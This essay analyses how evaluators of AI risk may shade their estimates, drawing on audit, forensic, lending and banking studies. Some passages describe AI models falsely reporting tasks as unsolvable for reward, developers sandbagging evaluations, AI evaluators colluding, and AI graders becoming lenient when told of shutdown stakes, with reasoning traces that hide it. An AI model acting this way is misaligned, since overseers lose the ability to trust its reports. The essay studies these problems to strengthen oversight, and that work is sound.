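Suppose avoiding a trigger is worth $50 million to a company. An inspector repeats one assessment in ten, and the repeat exposes a false report half the time. The chance of detecting a false report is then 5%, so the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter one. If the inspector checked every report, a penalty of just over $100 million would be enough.

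Repeat tests will also contradict some honest reports, because tests are noisy. Suppose one in ten checks on an honest company wrongly suggests a false report. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the 50% chance of a penalty for lying and the 10% chance for reporting honestly. The penalty has to exceed $1.25 billion, and an honest company can expect to lose a tenth of the penalty on each report. A regulator could reduce this loss by penalising only large contradictions, but small distortions near the threshold would then go unpunished.

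Back-checks have an advantage over rules against lying because an inspector can compare two results without knowing what anyone intended. Penalizing the discrepancy itself gives people prone to motivated reasoning a reason to be careful. But it also punishes honest mistakes, and a court may be reluctant to impose a billion-dollar fine over a difference in judgement. The company would pay the fine, while the person who skewed the estimate might already have left.

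Ideally, the inspector would check more often where the temptation to misreport is greater. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an AI model can earn a reward by reporting solvable tasks as unsolvable. The developer has to check a larger share of the "unsolvable" reports when honest work takes more effort. An inspector of AI companies might therefore concentrate on estimates just below a threshold, or on companies about to launch a product. A company that knew this could lower its estimate a little further to avoid attention, though the larger understatement would be easier to expose.

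Penalties can also lead to better-hidden misbehaviour. *Fixed or just hidden?* recommends that a developer who catches an AI cheating should first repair the test that rewarded it, rather than rely on punishment alone. A company fined for deleting bad results might similarly switch to methods that leave no record, such as stopping elicitation after a private conversation. Inspectors who repeat only the recorded tests would miss this, so a useful back-check has to include fresh elicitation, which requires access to the AI system and staff as skilled as the company's own. The next section describes a field trial that combined back-checks with changes to who chose and paid the auditors.

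### Tests that allow for falsification

A regulator who can't prevent all falsification can still plan for it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use the example of car makers that installed "defeat devices", software that reduced emissions only during tests. In their theory, someone who wants approval can falsify what goes into a test, at a cost that grows with the size of the falsification. The cost can include expected fines, so back-checks help raise it.

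Their solution is to set a stricter standard than the one the regulator actually wants to enforce. Suppose the regulator wants to approve AI systems with a risk below 10%. Approval is worth 1 to a company, and each percentage point of understatement reduces its payoff by 0.2. The regulator should then approve only systems with a reported risk of 5% or less. A company with a true risk of 11% would have to understate it by six points and lose 1.2 to gain 1, so it doesn't. A company with a true risk of 8% would lose only 0.6 by understating it by three points, so it lies and gets approval. The regulator ends up approving every system below 10% and none above. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because the false reports help the regulator reach the right decisions.

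The solution works less well when companies lose less by lying. Suppose that risks are evenly spread between 0% and 20%, and that a company loses only 0.08 for each percentage point of understatement, where approval is worth 1. A company at 11% would lose just 0.88 by claiming that its risk is zero. The regulator can guarantee approval only for a reported risk of zero, and has to approve honest reports of 11% with a probability of 12%, which is just enough to make lying unattractive. If companies lose even less by lying, the regulator also has to reject some safe systems at random. The test is useless if companies lose nothing by falsifying results and leave no trace.

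A regulator would find it very hard to defend using a lottery to approve a system known to be over the limit. The design also requires the regulator to know how reluctant companies are to lie, and to assume that they are all equally reluctant. If they aren't, a rule meant to correct for dishonesty can punish the more honest company. For example, suppose two companies have systems with a true risk of 8%. One understates the risk and gets approval, while the other refuses to lie and has to add safeguards.

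Detecting falsification helps most when falsifying is easy. If the regulator can see roughly how much someone has manipulated a test, it can discount the result, and Perez-Richet and Skreta show how to build this discount into the test so that manipulators gain less. For AI assessments, the regulator might be able to estimate manipulation from records of how long staff spent on elicitation and which tests they repeated.

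A regulator can also spread testing out over time. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who can hire a candidate, fire them or extend a costly probation, while a bad candidate can manipulate the evidence. The need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can't commit to a plan therefore either decides correctly after a delay or decides immediately and risks a mistake. If the employer can commit, the test stays the same throughout the probation, even when the employer is nearly certain about the candidate. For AI, this suggests a gradual release with steady testing instead of a single decisive exam before launch. The delay would be costly for the developer, and even a limited release would expose some people to the system before testing is complete.

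### Less weight on scores that are easy to manipulate

Another response is to let a manipulable score influence the decision less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a decision-maker who wants to match a decision to a person's true quality but sees only a score. People game their scores more when the score carries more weight. Some are better at gaming than others, so a high score may reflect either true quality or skill at gaming.

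In one of their examples, quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. If nobody gamed the score, the right weight on it would be 1. Once people respond to that weight, the average squared error is as large as if the decision-maker had ignored the score. A decision-maker who keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest data settles on 0.68, which cuts the error by about 68%. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, and cuts the error by 71%.

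The weight of 0.68 is the best response to the data it produces, so lowering it slightly barely affects how well the decision-maker uses that data. Lowering it also discourages gaming, which makes the data more accurate. But once people game the score less, it should get more weight. A decision-maker who set the weight at 0.59 would want to use 0.74 after seeing the resulting data, so they have to commit in advance to ignoring some of the information in it.

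This would be hard to do with a warning about catastrophic risk. A regulator who had deliberately discounted a high score would look negligent if the AI later caused harm. The regulator could instead discount only reassuring scores, which are easier to distort. Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that are linear in the score, so their result doesn't settle whether this would work.

Their analysis also suggests relying more on evidence that is harder to manipulate. For example, they recommend that credit scores give relatively more weight to the length of someone's credit history, if that is harder to manipulate, and less to the share of their available credit they are using. For AI, the computing power used in training is probably harder to disguise than a weak attempt at elicitation, but it is also a cruder guide to what a system can do.

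The case for a lower weight depends on companies differing in how much they understate their risk. If every company understated its risk by two points, a regulator could add the two points back. The advice can reverse if the decision-maker values skill at gaming, as a college might value the ability to study for a test. This exception is unlikely to apply to AI companies' risk reports.

### Paying experts to offset their stake

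An employer could offset an evaluator's stake in a decision with the kind of compensation Boutilier proposes for a mayor's weather forecaster. The employer would pay for accuracy and subtract whatever the evaluator gains from the decision. The evaluator wouldn't need to know how the employer will use the forecast.

Suppose a safety researcher's shares will lose $100,000 if a launch slips. Her employer could pay her $100,000 if the launch slips, or deduct $100,000 from her accuracy pay if it goes ahead. Either would make her financially indifferent to the launch date. But to ensure that experts take part, the decision-maker may have to offer as much as the largest difference the decision could make to them. A company could afford this for a small assessment team, but not for a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares.

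If the decision-maker knows the researcher's possible gain or loss from each option only to within a range $10,000 wide, Boutilier's bound implies that the researcher can gain at most $20,000 by lying. That maximum falls to $10,000 if the decision-maker always uses the same point in each range, such as the middle. Paying the researcher too much, however, would reward her for triggering the commitment. For example, a $150,000 bonus for a $100,000 loss would leave her $50,000 better off.

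Money may not offset other stakes, such as loyalty to colleagues or a belief that the company must stay ahead of a less careful rival. The company also has little reason to pay for the scheme if its executives prefer low estimates. Boutilier's analysis favours experts whose interests are small or already match the decision-maker's, so it may be easier to choose evaluators who don't hold shares than to compensate those who do.

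### Scoring evaluators against each other

When nobody can observe the true risk, a designer can still compare one evaluator's report with another's. Suppose two evaluators test the same AI separately. An evaluator who finds signs of danger thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will find them too, while one who finds none thinks the chance is 20%. Because the designer knows these figures, they can convert each report into a forecast of what the other evaluator will report, and use a proper scoring rule to reward accurate forecasts.

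With the quadratic rule that Bergemann, Koh and Morris use, an evaluator in this example scores 0.92 if the two reports match and −0.28 if they don't. If the other evaluator is honest, an evaluator who finds danger can expect to score 0.68 by reporting it and −0.04 by hiding it, a difference of 0.72 points. If avoiding the trigger is worth $1 million, a payment of about $1.4 million per point is enough to keep the evaluator honest.

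The payment depends heavily on how closely the two sets of findings are related. If an evaluator who finds danger thinks the other has a 55% chance of finding it too, and one who finds none thinks that chance is 45%, honesty gains an evaluator only 0.02 points. The payment then has to be $50 million per point. Bergemann, Koh and Morris prove that a designer can get honest reports whatever the stakes, provided that different private findings always lead to different beliefs about the other evaluators. But their result is for AI agents, whose rewards can be free and unlimited. Human evaluators have to be paid real money, and the designer has to know what each of them would believe about the others.

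Collusion is a more serious problem. If both evaluators agree always to report no danger, their reports always match and each scores 0.92, which is more than they would score by being honest. The safety commitment then never takes effect. The evaluators may not need to discuss this, since each can guess which answer the client prefers. The paper shows only that honesty is one stable outcome, and leaves the prevention of collusion to future work.

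Adding occasional checks against the truth doesn't fix peer scoring. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares paying evaluators only according to spot checks with a scheme that also scores them against their peers. For the broad class of peer-scoring methods it examines, the combined scheme needs at least as many checks as spot-checking alone to make honesty the outcome that evaluators prefer. A regulator that can run enough good back-checks may therefore do better to use them alone.

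Evaluators may be AI agents, which can exchange many messages quickly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging agents' messages, actions and changes to shared memory, because deterring collusion depends on credible detection rather than confessions.

A designer could also choose evaluators whose interests conflict, such as an auditor who wants repeat business and a campaign group that wants stricter rules. If one understates the risk by exactly as much as the other overstates it, reports of 6% and 14% imply a true estimate of 10%. Bergemann, Koh and Morris develop a more general version, in which the disagreement between two agents reveals both biases and the rewards correct for them. This works only if the designer knows how the biases are related, and in practice nobody knows whether the auditor understates the risk by as much as the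 campaign group overstates it.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

A company can have one group estimate the risk and another decide what to do about it. In the shading model, this lowers C for the estimators if they are no longer responsible for the launch date or the cost of safeguards. Their pay, promotion and shares must not depend on the decision either, which is difficult to arrange inside a company. For example, an employee whose savings are in company stock still has a stake in the decision after moving to a new reporting line.

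Decision-makers also keep a stake in the outcome when separate evaluators make the estimate. They can call an honest estimate of 12% tolerable, move the threshold, or choose more agreeable evaluators next time. Separation still helps if the evaluators publish their estimate before the decision and the decision-makers can't edit it. Outsiders can then see when the company has overruled its evaluators, rather than guess whether someone changed the estimate.

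How much power to give a separate decision-maker depends on whether its bias is worse than that of the actor it oversees. Bergemann, Koh and Morris study a supervisor who knows how biased an actor is but is biased too. In their setting both are AIs, but a similar problem arises when a safety committee oversees a product team. The supervisor may be able to approve or veto the actor, limit its actions, or set its rewards. More power lets the supervisor correct the actor more precisely, but also steer it towards the supervisor's own preferences.

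In one of their examples, the supervisor has a bias of 0.1, while the actor has either no bias or a bias of 0.3. If the chance that the actor is biased is below about 9%, the supervisor should only approve or veto. Between about 9% and 12%, the supervisor should limit the actions. Above about 12%, the supervisor should set the rewards, because the supervisor's small bias does less harm than the actor's large one. By analogy, a mildly biased safety committee should have wide powers over a team that is quite likely to be strongly biased, but only a veto over a team that is probably impartial.

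The paper also presents a set of reward schemes that works perfectly even if nobody knows the supervisor's exact bias, as long as it stays within a known limit. If the supervisor misdescribes the actor's bias, the chosen scheme rewards the actor for taking an extreme action in some situations. The supervisor would dislike this enough to make honesty the best choice. With a dangerous AI system, however, a single mistake by the supervisor could lead to an extreme action and cause the harm that the rules are supposed to prevent.

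## Controlled experiments on assessors and test scores

In theory, evaluators skew a risk estimate when they gain by it and have little to lose. Researchers can test this by changing what an assessor stands to gain while keeping the thing assessed the same. The cleanest such experiments involve assessments of factories, sex offenders and company accounts rather than AI models, but the assessors face much the same conflict of interest as an AI company's evaluators.

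### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the audit firm. Auditors must visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send the readings to the state regulator. On paper, there are safeguards. For example, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, when a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all the readings.

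Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around two large cities and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to the new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund, not the factory, paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
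- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories under the usual system. The regulator did not rely on the results, and the auditors' pay did not depend on them, so the checks show how auditors reported when they did not expect to be checked.

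The results are clearest for airborne particles. The table gives the share of readings just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit. The back-checks found that 59% did.

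The auditors' readings piled up just under the limit, but the back-checks did not show the same pile-up. They would have if the cause were innocent, such as factories cleaning up only as much as the law demanded, or the regulator setting the limit at a level that most of them could narrowly meet. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to document a very low one properly.

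The Gujarat auditors hid most violations, whereas evaluators in the shading model described earlier hide only small excesses because larger lies are worse for them. The auditors' behavior makes sense if they often hadn't taken a reading, since someone who invents a number doesn't know how big the lie is. Similarly, an AI company that never runs the most demanding version of a test doesn't know how far off its risk estimate is.

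Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect to 19 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 points less likely to report a pass at factories in the new system. So the improvement didn't come simply from more honest firms joining the new system.

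The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Some of the changes would probably do little alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. Higher fees without back-checks would give auditors more money for the same false reports.

Some evidence suggests that the accuracy pay had a separate effect. When it began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. But the researchers didn't randomise this change separately, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how reports would otherwise have changed over time. They had also shown auditors how the pay formula scored their first-year readings, so this feedback may have contributed to the rise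 along with the pay.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

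The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to serious penalties.

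The most accurate auditors earned only $350 more per audit than the least accurate, whereas the earlier example of back-checks on an AI company required a penalty of over $1 billion. A sum this small could work in Gujarat because auditors no longer gained much by pleasing the factory and could still lose their certificates.

An AI regulator would find this hard to copy. Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms and a standard procedure for measuring pollution. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model well, and they may use quite different methods. The new system also changed incentives only for outside auditors, while in AI the company's own staff usually produce the estimate that counts. Finally, the experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade over a longer period, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

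### Forensic experts hired by one side

A Gujarat auditor could report honestly by taking and recording a reading, but an AI evaluator often has to judge what mixed evidence means, more like a forensic psychologist assessing whether an offender is dangerous. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

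Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the deception worked. The researchers offered experts free training in two widely used risk-assessment tools in exchange for returning a few weeks later to score cases for pay. When the experts came back, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes telling them about the supposed legal case. He told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. Only four experts guessed that the case was invented.

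The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two sides didn't differ.

On a 40-point psychopathy checklist, prosecution experts scored about three points higher on average than defence experts in each of the three main cases. Pacific Standard reports that in research settings, two experts scoring the same person are within two points of each other 92% of the time. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary variation would produce a gap that large in fewer than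 3% of pairs.

Individual scores varied widely around the averages. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a blog article republished by a group that campaigns on sex-offence laws, gives the ranges for one case. Prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35, and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. Because these ranges overlap so much, the side that hired an expert was a poor predictor of that expert's score.

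The bias was also weaker on the other tool, the Static-99R. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* describes this tool as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. According to RSOL Wisconsin, the difference between the sides on the Static-99R was statistically significant in only one of four cases. If the same pattern holds for AI, a stake in the result should distort the interpretation of test scores more than the scores themselves.

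The experiment had no experts working for a neutral party, so it shows that the two sides disagreed but not which was further from the truth. The lawyer also hinted at future work, which makes it hard to separate loyalty from hope of more pay. Both influences were probably weaker than in real cases, where experts may deal with the same lawyers for months. In court, an opposing expert can at least expose the disagreement, but usually nobody with the opposite interest writes a counterpart to an AI company's risk report.

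The experts weren't good at noticing their own bias. Murrie told PBS's *Can juries rely on forensic experts* that everyone saw allegiance as a problem, but "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". Older experts suspected younger ones, and state employees suspected private practitioners.

Asking people to be even-handed may not help much. In experiments with students who played expert witnesses, *Allegiance bias in statement reliability evaluations* found that instructing them to consider arguments both for and against a hypothesis did not eliminate allegiance bias. The effect doesn't appear in every study. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* found no statistically significant difference in how credible mock experts rated a statement, whichever side had hired them, but those working for the defence focused more on evidence against the statement. An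 evaluator could similarly reach a fair overall verdict in an easy case while still giving inconvenient evidence less attention, which might matter more when the case is close.

### Whether rewarding honesty removes the bias

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first checked whether professional auditors bias their judgements, then tested whether such bias is deliberate. If it is, people should stop when honesty is rewarded more than bias.

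Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, less than half the largest effect in the forensic experiment. The first group would also have valued the items more favourably themselves, but that difference was not statistically significant.

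These auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a criminal conviction. But no real client or money was involved, so the experiment provides little evidence of how large the bias is in practice.

In the second experiment, with money at stake, Moore and colleagues divided 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and one agent for each side. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value before the buyer and seller negotiated a price. Each agent also gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within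 $3 million of this figure earned an extra $3.

An agent who had knowingly exaggerated for a client could now drop the exaggeration and collect the reward, but most agents apparently believed what they had said. The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by only about $0.1 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

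Moore and colleagues also varied how the agents earned their basic pay. Some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client negotiated a better price, and some could win up to $10 of future business from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, but only 56 agents were spread over three pay schemes and two sides, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

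The prospect of future business did change what agents told their clients. Only 17% of agents with that prospect endorsed the client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. The revisions they suggested were usually more extreme in the client's favour. A paid auditor hoping for repeat work could be similarly tempted to offer an AI company better arguments for the conclusion it wants.

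In a third experiment, all the agents received a fixed fee, so none gained financially by favouring the client. The private valuations still differed by about $5 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. The agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', 57% took it, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

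The bias therefore persisted despite a reward for accuracy, though the reward was only $3 and a larger one might have had more effect. The agents had also argued for one side before they tried to be impartial, so the experiments don't show how biased they would have been otherwise. Many AI evaluators may be in a similar position. For example, employees who help build a model and then answer a survey about its abilities, as some at Anthropic have done, may already have a view to defend.

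The results of the Gujarat experiment are more encouraging, because the auditors responded strongly to better incentives. Earlier work by Bazerman, Moore and others had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Duflo and colleagues present their experiment partly as a test of whether better incentives can overcome this.

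The two results are compatible if incentives affect effort and deliberate lying more than sincere misjudgement. Paying auditors can get them to take a reading, or to report one honestly, but payment does less to correct a biased valuation that an agent already believes. This suggests that rewarding accuracy at AI companies would improve the testing of a model more than the final judgement of what the tests mean. Giving that judgement to people who have never had to argue for the launch may reduce bias more than rewards would.

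### How far effort can move an AI model's score

A benchmark score depends heavily on how hard the tester tries, even though it looks more like an instrument reading than an expert's opinion. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change when an AI model gets more computing power during the test. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They used 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, and ran up to ten of them on each benchmark. The seven benchmarks cover software engineering, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity.

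The researchers gave each model a much larger budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. When a model was running out of room, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit answers many times. In one version of the test, the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and in the other it was not.

| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Budget in the experiment | Increase |
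|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |

Larger budgets substantially raised scores on some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the cybersecurity tests, but had less effect on others. Repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues studied them. Because they used general methods not tailored to each model or benchmark, more determined testers could probably raise the scores further.

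Part of the gain may not carry over to real use. For example, nobody tells a user which answer to an exam question is correct. Immediate feedback is more realistic in hacking, where an attacker can often see whether an attempt has worked.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software around it that may let it search the web, run programs or break a task into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on five recent models, using the same set of tasks for an AI assistant, and argues that published scores mix what a model can do with what its scaffold allows it to do.

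A tester can therefore publish quite different scores for the same model without reporting any false numbers. Suppose a model scores 30% with a typical token budget and 50% with a very large one, and a company treats 40% as a warning sign. If outsiders would accept any budget in that range as reasonable, the tester can avoid the warning by choosing a small one. The 20-point spread is the most the tester could take off the score this way without anyone noticing. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tried, the true spread is wider than 20 points. The spread also doesn't limit how far staff can shade their interpretation of the score.

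The tester can also have a respectable reason for choosing a small budget. Large budgets are expensive, and McFadyen and colleagues point out that low-budget scores are useful for judging what poorly funded attackers could do. But high-budget scores matter for judging what a well-funded group could do, so a company that wants to rule out serious misuse needs both.

Even using the same test for every model can become misleading. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher when they have large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A company that keeps a small budget fixed may therefore understate its models' abilities more with each new release, while appearing fair and consistent. The researchers recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets instead of a single figure.

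Publishing the budget would make weak elicitation easier to spot, but disclosure rules can't catch every case. *Frontier Lag* (2026) checked whether academic papers that measure AI capabilities disclosed details such as the scaffold, tools and prompting strategy. It warns that a paper could pass these checks and still understate a model's ability by using poor prompts or unsuitable settings.

Differences in elicitation also make back-checks harder. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges used the same procedures and equipment as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. If two testers get different scores for an AI model, one may simply have used a larger budget or a better scaffold.

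These studies measure how far effort can move a score. They do not vary what the testers stand to gain, so they show how much testers could deliberately skew a score but not how often they do. A developer could also sandbag, pushing the score below what any honest tester would get.

### AI graders that know the stakes

AI models often grade the answers of other AI models, because human grading is slow and expensive. McFadyen and colleagues used an AI grader for two of their seven benchmarks. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI graders become more lenient when told the consequences of their verdicts.

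They collected 1,520 AI responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, and had three AI models grade each one four times. The first time, they did not mention any consequences in the instructions. Each of the other three times, they added one sentence saying that low scores would lead to the model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

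The effect was largest for borderline responses, such as an accurate description of dangerous chemical reactions that leaves out safety advice. The table shows the share of 150 such responses that each grader called unsafe.

| Grader | No consequences mentioned | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
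| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

The largest drop, 9.8 percentage points, is a change of about 15 responses out of 150 in DeepSeek-R1's overall count. All nine changes in the table are towards leniency, including those for release, where a careful grader might be expected to become stricter because any harm would reach more people. The graders may have reacted to the mere mention of high stakes instead of reasoning through the consequences.

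The wider evidence is less clear. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons showed leniency, but they count comparisons with no change as lenient. The comparisons also share the same responses and baseline, so they are not 72 independent tests. For responses that were actually safe, fewer "unsafe" verdicts made the grader more accurate. The baseline instructions also had no extra sentence on a neutral subject, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of adding text.

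DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched the reasoning from 4,560 verdicts for words about retraining, shutdown, release or other consequences, and found none. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen no sign that the extra sentence mattered. However, a keyword search can miss indirect references, and the written reasoning may leave out things that influenced the verdict.

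The consequences fell on the model being judged and not on the graders, so the experiment is closer to a test of sympathy or caution than of self-interest. A model might behave differently when grading itself or another model from the same developer. The graders were also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

If the effect is real, a company could easily reduce it by leaving the consequences out of the grader's instructions. Doing the same with human evaluators would be much harder, because they usually know what their estimate will trigger.

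## Statistical traces of shading in other regulated industries

The Gujarat experiment changed its auditors' incentives, but researchers usually can't do that with a bank or an inspector. They can still look for shading in existing records by checking for bunching at a threshold, comparing reported risks with later losses, or comparing two evaluators' reports on the same thing.

### Bunching in car inspections and consumer loans

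In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust, and drivers choose which garage to use. *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012) studied tests from the downstate region in 2003. The number of cars at each emissions score dropped sharply at the legal limit. If garages reported honestly, that number should change smoothly from one score to the next.

Honest repairs before the test probably don't explain this. Pierce and Snyder looked at how scores changed when the state tightened its limits for two pollutants on 1 April 2003. About half of the cars that would have passed under the old limits but failed under the new ones now scored below the new limits. The shift appeared within a day, which is too fast for a wave of repairs. Owners also had little reason to repair early, because a second test after a repair was free.

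The rules made cheating easy. An inspector could abort the first test twice without reporting it, an allowance meant for faulty machines and botched procedures. An inspector who saw that a car was about to fail could stop the test, then divert some of the exhaust or substitute a cleaner car, and report only the final result. Garages had an incentive to do this because drivers tend to return to a garage that passes them and later pay it for servicing. Bennett and others, cited by Pierce and Snyder, found that garages with more competitors nearby pass more cars. Even so, about half of the cars newly at risk of failing did not move below the limit.

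New York's records didn't include the aborted tests. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) used records that did include similar discarded attempts, from 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank. A computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected those who missed a cut-off. Loan officers earned a bonus that depended on how much they lent, but not on whether borrowers repaid. They could change an applicant's details and run the rating again.

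In one case, an officer entered debts of €23,000 and the computer rejected the application. The application passed after the officer lowered the debt figure to €10,000 and slightly raised the applicant's income figure. The officer then tried a debt figure of €19,000, but the application failed again, and the officer went back to €10,000.

The table shows the average number of times officers ran the rating for applicants whose first result was just above or just below the cut-off.

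| Period | First rating just good enough | First rating just too poor |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 (cut-off at 14) | 2.09 | 3.23 |
| 2009–10 (cut-off at 11) | 1.93 | 2.76 |

When the bank moved the cut-off, the jump in reruns moved with it. Some reruns may have corrected honest typing errors, but such corrections shouldn't make approved loans more likely to default. Among loans approved exactly at the old cut-off, 12.2% of those with more than two runs defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1% of those with one or two. At the new cut-off, the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%.

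The bank's official systems kept only the last run, but a little-used risk system had archived all of them, which the officers generally didn't know. A later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), describes the manipulation as widespread and reports that low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. Similarly, if an AI company repeated tests that gave unwelcome results and kept only the final scores, its official record would not show that it had repeated tests selectively.

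### Banks' risk estimates and their later losses

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which can absorb losses. For a bank's trading business, the required amount depends on the bank's own estimate of its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the international rules in force during the study described below, the bank scaled this estimate up to ten days and multiplied it by at least three to get its capital requirement.

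Each day on which the bank loses more than its estimate counts as an exception. With up to four exceptions in a year, the bank is in the green zone and the multiplier stays at 3. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises and the bank has to show that its model is sound. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4 and the regulator can stop the bank from using its own model.

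This penalty is fairly weak. Suppose a bank's honest ten-day estimate is $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. If its daily losses follow a bell curve, they will exceed the understated figure on about 3% of days, or roughly eight days a year, so the bank will probably enter the yellow zone. But even a multiplier of 4 would raise the requirement to only $320 million, $20 million more than if the bank had been honest. The higher requirement would also come later, when the bank might find it easier to raise money.

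*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks take advantage of this, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. An honest bank with a good model should have about 0.63 exceptions per quarter no matter how risky its trades are, because riskier trades should also raise its risk estimate.

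When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, against an overall average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, so the result doesn't simply reflect a poor modelling team or a market crash. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that a bank whose capital was lower by this amount understated its risk by about 20%. The link between low capital and exceptions was more than four times as strong in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

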